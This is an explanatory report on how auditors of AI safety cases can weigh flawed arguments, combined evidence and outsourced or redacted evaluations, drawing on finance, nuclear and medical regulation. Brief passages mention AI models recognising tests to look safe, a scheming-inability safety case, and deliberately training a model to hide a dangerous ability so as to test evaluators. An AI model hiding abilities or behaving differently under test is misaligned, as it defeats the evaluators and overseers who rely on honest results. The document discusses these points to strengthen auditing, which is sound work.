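Suppose a developer puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a million. The auditor thinks there is a 1% chance that the argument is flawed, and that the risk would be one in a thousand if it were. Then:

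P(X) = 0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.001 × 0.01 ≈ 0.000011

The total risk is about eleven in a million, and ten of the eleven come from the chance of a flaw. If the developer refined its calculation and halved the stated risk, the total would fall only to about 10.5 in a million. Halving the chance of a flaw would reduce it to about six.

Ord and colleagues used retractions to estimate how often arguments are flawed. Journals had retracted about 6 in 100,000 papers in MEDLINE, a database of biomedical research. A statistical model suggested that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Ord and colleagues treat this as a lower bound for serious flaws, since many flawed papers are never retracted. The estimate is a rough guide at best, because some retractions are for misconduct and biomedical papers differ from safety arguments.

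Small mistakes are much more common. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of statistical results were wrong, mostly because of rounding and copying errors. Bloomfield and Rushby's summary of their confidence formulas mistakenly gives a weighted average as 0.865, although the sum printed beside it comes to 0.86.

An argument can also fail because its theory or model is inadequate. In the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, the designers understood the relevant physics, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7. The bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. Ord and colleagues therefore suggest separately estimating the chances that the theory is adequate, that the model is adequate given the theory, and that the calculation is correct. Multiplying the three gives P(A).

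Their main test case is particle colliders. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in the United States, some people feared that it might create "strange matter" that would convert the whole Earth into strange matter too. A key analysis in the collider's safety report put the risk below two in a billion for each year of operation. The analysis had about 30 steps. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the stated risk.

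In 2005, after the collider had been running for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom found a flaw in the analysis. It had treated the survival of the Earth and the stars as evidence of safety. But people can exist only where a planet has survived, so they would observe a surviving planet even if such disasters were common. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this and calculated a risk below one in a trillion per year, which was lower than the original estimate. The case shows that experts can miss a serious flaw for years, and that the conclusion of a flawed argument can still be true.

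This makes P(X | not A) the hardest part of the formula to estimate, as Ord and colleagues accept. For the Large Hadron Collider, they supposed that society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths and that the safety argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious flaw. The collider would then be acceptable only if the chance of disaster given such a flaw was below 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume such a low figure without a substantial argument. But they had no evidence that the true figure was higher, so their calculation shows a gap in the safety report and does not show that the collider was dangerous.

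The formula is more persuasive against very small probabilities. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster at the collider when he spoke at a conference. Physics may imply a number like that, but nobody can be that sure of having applied the physics correctly.

Ord and colleagues also apply the formula to their own paper. Suppose a report puts a risk at one in a billion and their method raises it to one in a million. Even if there is a 90% chance their method is wrong, the best estimate is still about one in ten million, a hundred times the report's figure.

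A second, independent argument can reduce the chance of an undetected flaw. In 2008, Giddings and Mangano gave three arguments for not fearing black holes from the Large Hadron Collider, each of which matters only if the ones before it fail. Several physical theories imply that the black holes would decay almost at once. If they didn't decay, they would be dangerous only if they could quickly lose their electric charge, which current physics makes unlikely. If they could lose it, the long lives of white dwarfs and neutron stars, which cosmic rays constantly strike, imply that the black holes would grow too slowly to threaten the Earth.

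### Two arguments for one claim

Engineers call this a multi-legged argument. Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station used one for the software that shuts down the reactor in an emergency. One leg relied on the quality of the design process, and the other on tests and analysis of the finished software.

If each of two legs gives 90% confidence in a claim, it is tempting to multiply the doubts and claim 99%. Bloomfield and Littlewood point out that this requires the legs to be independent, which is unlikely. They work through an example in which each leg consists of a statistical test that leaves a 10% doubt, and depends on an assumption that has a 10% chance of being false. One leg alone gives at least 81% confidence. The benefit of the second leg depends on how often both assumptions are false together:

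| Chance that both assumptions are false | Confidence with two legs |
|---|---|
| 10% (they always fail together) | 81% |
| 5% | 85.5% |
| 1% (the same as for independent assumptions) | 89.1% |

These figures are cautious because they assume that two sound legs support the claim no more strongly than one. If two sound legs together proved the claim, and the assumptions were independent, the confidence would be 97.2%. Combining different kinds of evidence also raises confidence. With the same 10% doubts and independent assumptions, a test plus a mathematical proof gives 98.1%.

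Bloomfield and Littlewood doubt that assumptions are often independent, even when they have nothing obvious in common. If engineers discover that their tests did not represent real use, they have probably misunderstood other things about the system as well.

Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, built a more detailed model. One leg was a long run of failure-free tests, and the other was a proof that the software matched its specification. The legs were dependent because a mistake in the specification could also affect the oracle, the method for deciding whether the software had passed a test. In one fairly plausible example, each leg alone left a 12% doubt, and the two together left 4.5%. That is a large reduction, but multiplying the doubts as if the legs were independent would have given 1.4%, about a third of the correct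 figure.

Littlewood and Wright also found that good news can reduce confidence. In an extreme example, an imaginary expert was 99.6% confident in a system before testing. The system then passed 17,921 tests without a failure, and the expert's confidence fell to 66.8%. The expert had expected a good but imperfect system, which would have failed about seven times. A faulty oracle was a better explanation for the perfect record, and its probability rose from 0.6% to 47%. Littlewood and Wright were searching for strange results when they found this example, and they don't claim that real experts hold such beliefs. But if an AI model never misbehaves in thousands of difficult tests, an auditor has a similar reason to check the grader and to ask whether the model recognised the tests.

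### Can anyone trust the numbers?

All of these methods need someone to supply the starting probabilities. To make these more consistent, Barrett and colleagues suggest a version of the Delphi method in which language models play all the experts on a panel, making estimates, comparing their reasoning and revising. Other people can then rerun the process and read the reasoning behind each estimate. But a repeatable estimate can still be wrong. If the panel consists of copies of one model, its members have the same training data and may make the same mistakes, so ten simulated experts might provide little more evidence than one.

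Engineers were arguing about such calculations long before anyone applied them to AI. Graydon and Holloway (2016), two NASA researchers, reviewed the existing proposals in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*. They knew of little evidence that any technique would give trustworthy results in practice. Most authors had only given an example with a plausible answer, without testing their technique in an experiment or against past cases. Graydon and Holloway changed some of those examples and got implausible answers.

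In one example, a system was safe if its designers had dealt with every hazard on a list. When Graydon and Holloway cut confidence that the list was complete from 99.9% to 0.01%, confidence in the system's safety fell only from about 90% to 86%. In another example, averaging the confidence in two claims, 95% and 50%, gave 72.5%. Splitting the stronger claim into ten smaller ones, each still at 95%, raised the average to 90.9% without any new evidence.

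Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their new method avoids these problems because they calculate confidence only after reviewers have judged every claim in the argument true. Reviewers would reject an argument that relied on a hazard list with a 0.01% chance of being complete. This is a good answer for extreme cases, but it leaves open how low confidence has to be before reviewers reject a claim. They call the second example contrived because ten small pieces of evidence would each deserve less confidence than the whole. A simpler answer is that, under their own weighted average, the result stays at 72.5% if the ten pieces share the weight of the original claim.

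The new method can still give odd results. In one of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples, testing gives 95% confidence that a program contains no unreachable code, and an automated analysis gives 90%. Together they give 99.5%. Bloomfield and Rushby then multiply this by 90%, their confidence that the two methods are different enough, and get 89.5%, which is lower than the confidence from testing alone. But under their own rule for overlapping claims, testing would still give 95% even if the two methods overlapped completely. Bloomfield and Rushby also support their method with worked examples rather than trials, which was Graydon and Holloway's main complaint about earlier proposals.

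The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case had another reason for grading the evidence in words instead of numbers. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, the main disagreements were about whether the tests measured the right abilities and whether the results applied to real use. More precise arithmetic would not have settled either question. The reviewers did not estimate confidence in the main claim because too many doubts about the argument were unresolved.

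Words can also mislead. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961, US officials interpreted the phrase "fair chance" differently, which contributed to a major strategic failure. Before the *Challenger* disaster of 1986, engineers were seriously worried about how the space shuttle's seals would behave in the cold, but managers relied on numerical risk estimates that were far too optimistic. Bloomfield and Rushby use both examples to argue that numbers can sharpen people's judgement or suppress it.

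### What numbers are still good for

An auditor can use rough probabilities to decide what to check next, compare two versions of an argument, and see how much the conclusion depends on assuming that the sources are independent. A single figure for overall confidence would require exact probabilities, so the auditor should report a range and the assumptions behind it.

Suppose the argument that Larch can't break into a company's network now needs three premises. The auditor has 5% doubt that the exercises are easier than real break-ins, 10% doubt about the outside evaluator's finding that extra attempts make no difference, and 5% doubt about the forecast of Larch's progress. These doubts add up to 20%, so the auditor can be at least 80% confident that the whole argument holds. The confidence can't be more than 90%, because the evaluator's finding is only 90% likely to be true.

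The evaluator's finding is the most doubtful of the three, so the developer considers paying for a second evaluation. If the new evaluator uses different exercises and software, and has an independent 20% chance of wrongly confirming the finding, the chance that both evaluators are wrong is about 2%. The lower bound on confidence in the whole argument then rises to about 88%. But if the new evaluator copies the first one's test, any flaw in the design will affect both results, and the bound may stay close to 80%.

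The formula from Ord and colleagues shows how much risk the remaining doubt could leave. Larch might still be safe if the argument failed, but suppose the chance of a serious break-in would then be 1%. With a 20% chance that the argument fails, the risk would be about 1 in 500, even if the developer's own estimate was zero. Better evidence could reduce the 20%. The developer could also reduce the 1%, for example by limiting Larch's internet access, which would help even if every cited source turned out to be wrong.

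## How auditing, nuclear supply and medical regulation rely on outside evidence

Accountants, nuclear operators and medical regulators also rely on work they did not do, and they had rules for using it long before AI safety cases existed. The rules set out what someone must show before another party's work counts as evidence, and who is responsible if that work is wrong. Several of these rules have failed, with serious consequences, and an auditor of AI safety cases can learn at least as much from the failures as from the rules.

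### Financial audit

A financial auditor gives an opinion on whether a company's accounts contain serious misstatements. Many countries use the International Standards on Auditing (ISAs), which the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes and national regulators adopt, sometimes with changes.

**Published information and the company's own experts.** IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 500* (2023), the Irish edition of the general standard on audit evidence (ISA 500), bases the checks on whom the information was for. An external information source provides information that suits many users, as a central bank does when it publishes inflation figures. A management's expert does work for the company being audited, such as estimating its pension liability. A firm of actuaries can be both if it publishes mortality tables for everyone and also makes an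 estimate for one client.

By this test, the benchmark paper in the safety case for Larch, the invented coding assistant, comes from an external information source. An evaluator hired by Larch's developer is a management's expert, even though the safety case cites both in the same reference list.

The auditor considers an external information source's authority and track record, its methods, any disclaimers, and any contradictory information. The auditor also asks whether the company could have influenced the information. AI benchmarks can fail this check. *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2025) points out that OpenAI secretly had access to the questions and many of the answers in FrontierMath, a benchmark from the research group Epoch AI. The paper argues that such access can invalidate a benchmark through selection effects even if the company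 never trains on the questions.

When only one body publishes a figure and that body is credible, the auditor may only need to compare the company's figure with the published one. If the body is not credible, the auditor may have to ask how it produced the figure. An auditor who still lacks a sufficient basis for judging the information, and cannot get the evidence another way, may have a "limitation on scope", which can affect the audit opinion.

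For a management's expert, the auditor has to:

1. evaluate the expert's competence, capabilities and objectivity, where capabilities include having enough time and resources for the job
2. understand the work
3. decide whether the work is appropriate evidence for the particular claim.

Anthropic's survey of 16 employees would fall under these rules. The employees may be very competent, but their objectivity would need a close look because they work for the company they are assessing.

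ISA 620 applies when the auditor brings in an expert, such as a property valuer. The auditor must assess the expert's competence, capabilities and objectivity, and then assess the work separately, because even an excellent valuer will get the wrong value from incorrect rent figures. This second assessment covers whether the findings are reasonable and consistent with other evidence, whether the methods and assumptions suit the case, and whether the source data are relevant, complete and accurate.

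In January, the IAASB (2026) explicitly banned auditors from using an expert's work if the expert lacks competence or capabilities, or if the auditor cannot reduce the threats to the expert's objectivity to an acceptable level. According to the IAASB's *Basis for Conclusions* (2026), the old standard already implied this, but the board wanted auditors to apply it more consistently. The ban covers audits of financial periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026.

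The board decided not to require auditors to obtain written information about an expert's interests, because not every code of ethics demands it. For AI evaluators, a written statement would be worth requiring, since it would give a later reviewer something to check.

**Outsourced services.** Many companies pay another firm to run their payroll or keep their records. ISA 402, adopted in Britain as the FRC's *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 402* (2018), lets the company's auditor use a report by an auditor hired by the service firm. A type 1 report covers the design of the service firm's controls on a given date. A type 2 report also covers whether the controls worked over a period, and describes the tests and their results.

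Before using either report, the company's auditor must be satisfied that the second auditor is competent and independent of the service firm, and that the report follows adequate standards. To rely on a type 2 report, the company's auditor also checks its dates, how long ago the tests were done and whether they are relevant to the claims in the accounts.

Two further rules would suit AI safety cases particularly well. First, a service firm may assume that its clients have their own controls. A payroll firm, for example, might assume that each client tells it promptly when someone leaves. If a client doesn't, the payroll will be wrong even if all the firm's controls work. The benchmark in Larch's safety case has a similar condition, which is that the attacker has no password. Second, if the report leaves out a subcontractor whose work matters, the auditor must apply the whole standard again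 to that subcontractor. An auditor who follows a citation chain to its root source does much the same.

**Other auditors.** A multinational's auditor usually relies on other auditors to examine some of its subsidiaries. Under the IAASB's *International Standard on Auditing 600 (Revised)* (2022), the partner in charge of the group audit remains ultimately responsible. The partner must confirm that the other auditors will comply with the independence rules and determine that they have the skills and time for the work. The group auditor then supervises them, evaluates what they report and decides whether to read more of their working papers. If the partner has serious concerns about them, the group auditor must obtain the evidence without involving them.

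ISA 600 also deals with small errors that add up. Suppose a group has ten subsidiaries and the limit on error in its accounts is €10 million. If each subsidiary's auditor let €10 million of error through, the total could reach €100 million, so the limit for each subsidiary must be lower than the limit for the group. Doubts about the premises of a safety case add up in the same way.

The final audit report must not mention the other auditors unless the law requires it, in which case the report must state that the mention does not reduce the group auditor's responsibility. AI safety cases should keep the principle about responsibility but name their sources, because readers can't trace a premise to an unnamed source.

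Companies often give their auditors electronic copies of outside documents, such as purchase orders, and could alter them first. In 2024, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of US listed companies, adopted a rule on this that applies to financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025. The PCAOB's *Policy Statement Regarding Implementation of Paragraph .10A of AS 1105, Audit Evidence* (2025) explains that the auditor must understand where the information came from and how the company handled it, and must either test the information for changes or test the company's controls over it.

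Under the policy statement, however, the PCAOB will not object if an auditor skips the separate test after concluding that there is no more than a remote possibility that someone changed the information enough to make it unreliable. This saves work where the risk is low, but an auditor who misjudges the risk may never run the test that would reveal the mistake.

An AI developer could also edit an evaluator's report before passing it on, so an auditor should get any report that matters directly from the evaluator. Getting it directly doesn't help if the evaluator's original report is false.

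### Wirecard's missing money

Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in June 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion of its cash did not exist. The cash had supposedly come from business that partners handled for it in Asia. On paper, that business produced half of Wirecard's revenue and all of its profits, according to The Irish Times' *EY audit failings on Wirecard laid bare in ‘dynamite’ report*.

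The accountancy firm EY approved Wirecard's accounts for almost a decade. The Irish Times' *EY failed to ask for Wirecard bank statements for three years* reports that between 2016 and 2018 EY did not check directly with OCBC, the Singapore bank that supposedly held Wirecard's money. Instead, EY relied on documents and screenshots from Wirecard and from the trustee that was supposed to be looking after the money. OCBC later said that neither Wirecard nor the trustee had ever had an escrow account there, according to Fortune (2020).

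The trustee's director had issued 13 false letters stating that the firm held more than €1.1 billion for Wirecard. In January 2026, a court sentenced the director to ten years in prison and a businessman who had instigated five of the letters to six and a half years, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Two Individuals Convicted And Sentenced For Falsification Of Accounts* (2026). Both said they would appeal. A verdict in a separate criminal trial in Munich is due on 14 January, according to dpa-AFX's *WDH/Wirecard* (2026).

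Under ISA 500, evidence from outside a company is generally more reliable than evidence from inside it, though the standard allows for exceptions. The trustee's letters did come from outside, but the trustee was only a secondary source, since the money was supposed to be in a bank. An auditor at another firm said that getting independent confirmation of a bank balance was "equivalent to day-one training at audit school".

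A special investigator for the German parliament found that EY appeared to have checked the Asian revenue for 2018 only indirectly, through confirmations from the trustee and the partners. The confirmations contained inconsistencies that could have alerted EY. The available data were also too coarse for anyone to check individual transactions. EY has repeatedly said that it was deceived by the fraud and that its auditors acted professionally and in good faith.

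Germany's audit regulator called EY's opinions "objectively inaccurate", according to PYMNTS. GRIP's *EY banned and fined by German regulator over Wirecard work* reports that the regulator fined the firm €500,000 and barred it from taking on new listed clients in Germany for two years. EY did not challenge the penalty in court but said this did not mean it agreed with the findings.

The IAASB is consulting on stricter tests of relevance and reliability in its *Proposed Revisions for Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026), and its *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) schedules the final version for late 2027. Clearer rules may help, but the existing rules already required auditors to consider whether their evidence was reliable. If the reports are right, one enquiry to the bank could have exposed the false balance.

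### Nuclear parts and the laboratories that test them

In the United States, quality assurance for nuclear plants follows Appendix B to Part 50 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR 50). Its 18 criteria cover design, purchasing, testing, records and audits. A plant operator may delegate quality assurance work but remains responsible for it. Before installing a purchased part in a safety system, the operator needs documents showing that the part meets the requirements. The documents can draw on an assessment of the supplier, an inspection at the factory or an examination on delivery.

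Many manufacturers have no nuclear quality programme, because they sell few parts to nuclear plants. An operator can still use their products through commercial-grade dedication, which means accepting an ordinary part after verifying the properties that matter to safety. Suppose a plant needs a relay, a type of electrical switch, to start a cooling pump in an emergency. The engineers would:

1. Work out what the relay must do in an emergency and how it could fail.
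2. List its critical characteristics, which are the properties it needs to do that job, and set an acceptable limit for each. The relay might have to close within 50 milliseconds and keep working during an earthquake.
3. Verify each characteristic. They can test the delivered relay, survey the manufacturer's quality controls, watch the relay being made or study how similar relays have performed. A good performance record is usually not enough by itself.
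4. Record the results and accept the relay for that use.

Whoever carries out the dedication also becomes responsible for evaluating defects and reporting them to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

The benchmark paper in Larch's safety case resembles the relay because it was written for other researchers, not for a safety case. Larch's developer could "dedicate" the paper by listing what the premise needs from it, for example that the testers had not practised on the exercises and that the exercises cover an attacker who has stolen a password. The developer would then check each item against the study's records, and could not accept the paper just because other researchers respect it.

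**When accreditation is enough.** Operators also buy laboratory services, such as instrument calibration. Since February 2015, they have been able to accept a laboratory's accreditation instead of surveying the laboratory themselves, provided the accrediting body belongs to an international mutual recognition agreement. *Endorsement of ISO/IEC 17025*, a letter to the NRC about a newer edition of the international standard for laboratories, gives the date of the NRC's approval.

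Accreditation replaces only the survey. Operators must still carry out a technical evaluation and document the critical characteristics and how they will verify them, according to guidance from the industry's Nuclear Energy Institute (2020). When the results arrive, the NRC expects operators to check that the laboratory has certified that the work was within its accredited scope and met the purchase order. The NRC also requires operators to forbid subcontracting and to send the order directly to the laboratory that will do the work. Otherwise, an accredited laboratory could certify tests done by a laboratory that nobody had assessed.

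Documents can still be false. In 2013, South Korea's nuclear regulator discovered that a testing company had forged safety test results for control cables in several reactors, and ordered two running reactors to shut down. The cables had not passed the test, yet the forged results had made it through a supply chain with formal quality requirements. For a part like this, an operator should get the original test data from the laboratory or repeat a sample of the tests.

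The American rules may soon change. Power Magazine reports that the NRC proposed a 553-page overhaul of reactor licensing on 1 July 2026. The overhaul would let operators use a streamlined set of quality criteria instead of Appendix B, according to the American Nuclear Society's *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp*. In April, the NRC (2026) also proposed a rule for reviewing reactor designs that the Department of Energy or the Department of War had already authorised. The NRC would then face the same problem as an auditor who relies on another auditor's work, because a design that is acceptable for a military base may need different evidence for a commercial plant.

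### Medicines: files that the applicant cannot read

A company that wants to sell a medicine in the United States may buy the active ingredient from a supplier that keeps its manufacturing process secret. The supplier can put the details in a drug master file, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can read but the applicant cannot. The process works as follows:

1. The supplier sends the file to the FDA, which neither approves nor rejects it at this stage.
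2. The supplier writes a letter authorising the FDA to consult the file for a particular applicant, who includes a copy in the application.
3. The FDA reviews the relevant parts of the file when it reviews that application. If it finds a problem, it gives the supplier the details and tells the applicant only that the file is deficient.
4. If the supplier later changes the file, it must notify every applicant that relies on it.

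A drug master file is not proof of quality, because the FDA may never have reviewed it. The supplier is responsible for the file's contents, but the applicant remains responsible for the finished medicine. For example, the applicant's own quality staff must approve or reject products that a contractor makes. The system can keep the supplier's trade secrets from the applicant because the regulator can read them and has the legal power to inspect the factory and refuse the application.

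The FDA also relies on laboratories that applicants choose and pay. In February 2024, it warned that a growing number of medical device applications contained unreliable data from outside laboratories, many of them in China and India. Some of the data were fabricated or copied from other applications. The FDA told device makers to check the laboratories and their data themselves, and said it could not authorise a device based on data it could not trust. Later that year, it sent warning letters to two Chinese testing firms.

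The same problem has occurred with medicines. In June 2024, the FDA announced that it would no longer accept studies from Synapse Labs, an Indian contract research company. Manufacturers had used these studies to show that their generic medicines worked in the same way as the originals, and they had to repeat them elsewhere. The medicines came from different companies and had separate approvals, but they all lost their supporting evidence at once because it came from the same source. An auditor who finds that one evaluator's work supports several safety cases should notify all the developers concerned if that work proves unreliable.

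### A hip implant with 95 ancestors

Many medical devices reach the US market without a clinical trial. Under the 510(k) clearance procedure, the manufacturer shows that a new device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on the market. The two must have the same intended use. If their technology differs, the manufacturer must show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate and that the difference does not raise different questions of safety or effectiveness.

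The predicate, the existing device to which a new one is compared, may itself have reached the market by comparison with an earlier device. This chain can go back to devices sold before the modern rules began in 1976. The manufacturer remains responsible for its device, but the evidence of safety may be many comparisons back, or may never have existed.

Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg (2013) traced one such chain in *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant*. They started with DePuy's ASR XL, an artificial hip in which a metal ball moves inside a metal cup. The FDA had cleared it without a clinical trial. They used the FDA's clearance records to find the implant's predicates, then the predicates of those predicates. The chain went back more than five decades and included 95 devices, among them 15 femoral heads and sleeves (parts of the ball side of the joint) and 52 parts for the socket.

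Some of the early metal-on-metal hips in this ancestry had already gone out of use because they failed too often. The ASR hips also failed, and DePuy recalled them in 2010, after about 93,000 patients worldwide had received one. British data showed that surgeons had to replace about one in eight ASR XL hips within five years.

Small differences can add up along such a chain even if every comparison is honest. Suppose each new version of a part is 5% thinner than the last. Each version closely resembles its predecessor, but the tenth new version is only about 60% as thick as the original (0.95¹⁰), so the evidence for the original may no longer apply.

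Citation chains can drift in the same way. The hip implant's chain was also weak at its start, because it began with devices sold before 1976, which had reached the market without the modern review.

Supporters of the 510(k) route argue that requiring a trial for every change would delay useful improvements, and most cleared devices do not lead to disaster. One case can't show how often the route fails. But a committee of the US Institute of Medicine emphasised in 2011 that equivalence is not the same as safety. In 2016, the FDA began requiring makers of metal-on-metal total hip replacements to submit evidence of safety and effectiveness in a full application for approval.

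AI developers make similar arguments when they infer that a new model is safe because it resembles the previous one. METR objected to this when Anthropic compared Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.5. If a developer argues this way for five models in a row, an auditor should compare the fifth with the last model that had a full assessment, not only with the fourth.

### The aircraft that was "safe anyway"

A Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, soon after refuelling in the air. The aircraft was lost and all 14 people on board died. The fire probably started when escaped fuel touched a hot pipe. The danger came from the aircraft's original design and later modifications, including the in-flight refuelling equipment.

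The Nimrod had a recent safety case, which should have identified this danger. The defence company BAE Systems had prepared it for the Ministry of Defence, drawing heavily on existing records, and another company, QinetiQ, had acted as independent adviser. In the *Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave found that those involved had widely assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

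BAE Systems handed over its work with about 40% of the hazards still marked "open" and another 30% "unclassified". The company did not make this clear to the ministry, whose team did not examine the work closely enough to notice. QinetiQ supported the safety case without properly checking BAE Systems' reports. Each of the three organisations could assume that another had done the checking.

The flying record was also weaker evidence than it seemed. If the yearly chance of a particular kind of disaster is p, the chance that a fleet flies for 30 years without one is (1 − p)³⁰. This equals 5% when p is about 9.5%, so the record is still consistent with a disaster roughly once every ten years. The calculation also assumes that the aircraft and its use stayed the same, but both had changed for the Nimrod.

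A developer who cites an AI model's incident-free months should do the same calculation. They should also explain whether anyone would have noticed an incident, and whether the model has since gained new tools or new kinds of users.

### Which rules carry over to AI

Several rules recur across these fields:

| Rule | Financial audit | Nuclear supply | Medicines and devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whoever relies on the work stays responsible | The group audit partner answers for the whole audit | The operator answers for the quality of purchased parts | The manufacturer answers for the finished product |
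| The other party must be fit for the job | The auditor assesses competence and objectivity | The operator surveys the supplier or accepts a laboratory's accreditation | The FDA can inspect laboratories and reject their data |
| The work must suit the new use | The auditor checks dates, scope and conditions | Engineers verify the critical characteristics | The FDA reviews a master file for each application |
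| Someone must look behind the document | The auditor asks the bank | The operator tests the part | The FDA reads the secret file |

The rule on responsibility applies to AI unchanged. A developer that relies on a benchmark paper should be as responsible for the premise it supports as if its own staff had done the research. The rule that cited work must suit its new use also applies, because an auditor can compare dates, populations and conditions without an agreed measure of AI risk.

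Accreditation is harder to transfer to AI evaluation. A calibration laboratory can compare a pressure gauge with a reference instrument, and other laboratories can repeat the measurement. If two evaluators disagree about whether a model can break into a network, they have no reference instrument to settle it, and they may have used different tools, prompts or definitions of success. Accreditation could show that an evaluator kept good records and followed its own method, but not that the method measures the danger.

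Few bodies could provide even that. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, describe standards for how companies work with outside assessors as being at an early stage. They propose an accreditation programme for AI auditors and an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. They define four levels of assurance and place the best current practice at the lowest. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, which is not yet feasible. An AI auditor could therefore follow the best current practice and still miss a fraud like Wirecard's.

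A fixed standard could also become outdated before many evaluators had met it. Manheim and colleagues note that in less than a year ChatGPT changed its underlying models and then became able to work with images. They expect a standard written today to be insufficient within a year, and propose a permanent board to keep revising the standards. The board would help, but it would still need evidence that its chosen tests work.

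Such evidence could come from a version of the proficiency tests that laboratories take, in which they analyse samples whose composition the organisers already know. Researchers could train a model to have a dangerous ability and hide it, then ask evaluators to find it without telling them what it is. Missing the ability would reveal a limit of an evaluator's method, while finding it would justify some trust, though a naturally occurring ability might be harder to detect than a planted one.

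Reputation is also a poorer guide in AI than in finance. Under ISA 500, an auditor can consider general market acceptance, which makes sense for a price index that investors have used for decades. A popular AI benchmark may be only a year or two old, and Humanity's Last Exam contained faulty answers despite its popularity. Even an evaluator's long record of success with earlier models may not continue with models that can recognise a test.

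The rules on access depend on the auditor's power to refuse. Under ISA 600, if management's restrictions would leave the auditor unable to give an opinion on the accounts, the auditor must turn down the job or resign. If it can do neither, it must state publicly that it cannot give an opinion. A listed company needs an audit opinion, so its management has a strong reason to allow access. Most AI developers can publish a safety case without an auditor's opinion, and Brundage and colleagues report that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use private information.

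An AI auditor can still adopt part of the rule without a change in the law. Before starting work, the auditor can insist on the right to publish a list of the premises it lacked a sufficient basis to judge. The developer could still refuse to show the evidence, but readers would know which parts of the safety case nobody outside the company had checked.

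## Evidence that the auditor cannot inspect

A citation chain may end at a document that nobody will show the auditor. Suppose an outside evaluator, working under a confidentiality agreement, gave Larch, the invented coding assistant, ten attempts at each exercise. The report gives the score of 4 out of 50, but the auditor cannot see the logs behind it. How far the auditor can rely on the premise then depends on who has read the logs.

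### Who has seen the evidence

In the best case, the auditor signs the same agreement and reads the logs. The auditor can then check the premise as usual, but the public sees only the verdict and has to trust the auditor's judgement.

The auditor often gets only a summary of the evidence. According to METR, the automated-research section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal test suites, monitoring for signs of acceleration and a staff survey. The report summarised the results. METR had seen some of the evidence through other projects but did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave this evidence out of the report. A summary can hide simple mistakes, as when Anthropic counted a missing survey answer as a "no".

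Sometimes nobody outside the company sees the evidence, and the premise depends on the developer's word. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI answered an "assurance checklist", and the answers made METR more confident that its test results were not misleading. Specific written answers are better than a general promise because they leave less room for evasion and a false one would be easier to prove later, but they are still testimony. Outside readers could not see everything OpenAI had confirmed, because METR's public report left out some of the checklist's wording. Sato, of METR, listed this among the redactions and said that none of them affected the report's conclusions or tone.

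### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) led Cotra and the AI Futures Project to raise their estimates of how fast AI is advancing. Few outsiders have had as much access to an AI company as METR's evaluators did, but the published report leaves out an unusual amount of what they saw.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that METR controlled its own methods and conclusions but that Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR saw benchmark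 scores for unreleased models but neither requested nor received access to try the models, so it relied on Anthropic's tests for those scores.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The benchmark estimate was 1.9 times. Three different ranges surround these figures, and a later author could easily cite the wrong one:

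| Range | What it covers |
|---|---|
| 1.5 to 2.8 times | Uncertainty in each model's benchmark score |
| 1.1 to 2.9 times | Different ways of analysing the benchmarks |
| 1.3 to 3 times | Rates that would not have surprised METR, given everything it saw |

The first range looks the most rigorous because it is a 95% confidence interval, but it doesn't account for the choice of which models to include. When METR added models from other developers, the estimate fell to 1.4 times. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

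METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It was much less certain of its guess that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on the share. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now tried far more ideas. Another thought that hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal Slack polls, employees estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. METR treated this as very loose evidence.

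### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR therefore published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the evidence METR could not discuss included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR told readers they had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

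Relying on METR's conclusion requires trust in its judgment as well as its honesty. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. The METR team had read the same material but did not agree unanimously on the main finding. A reader who believes the whole report could reasonably have reached a different conclusion if they had seen the evidence.

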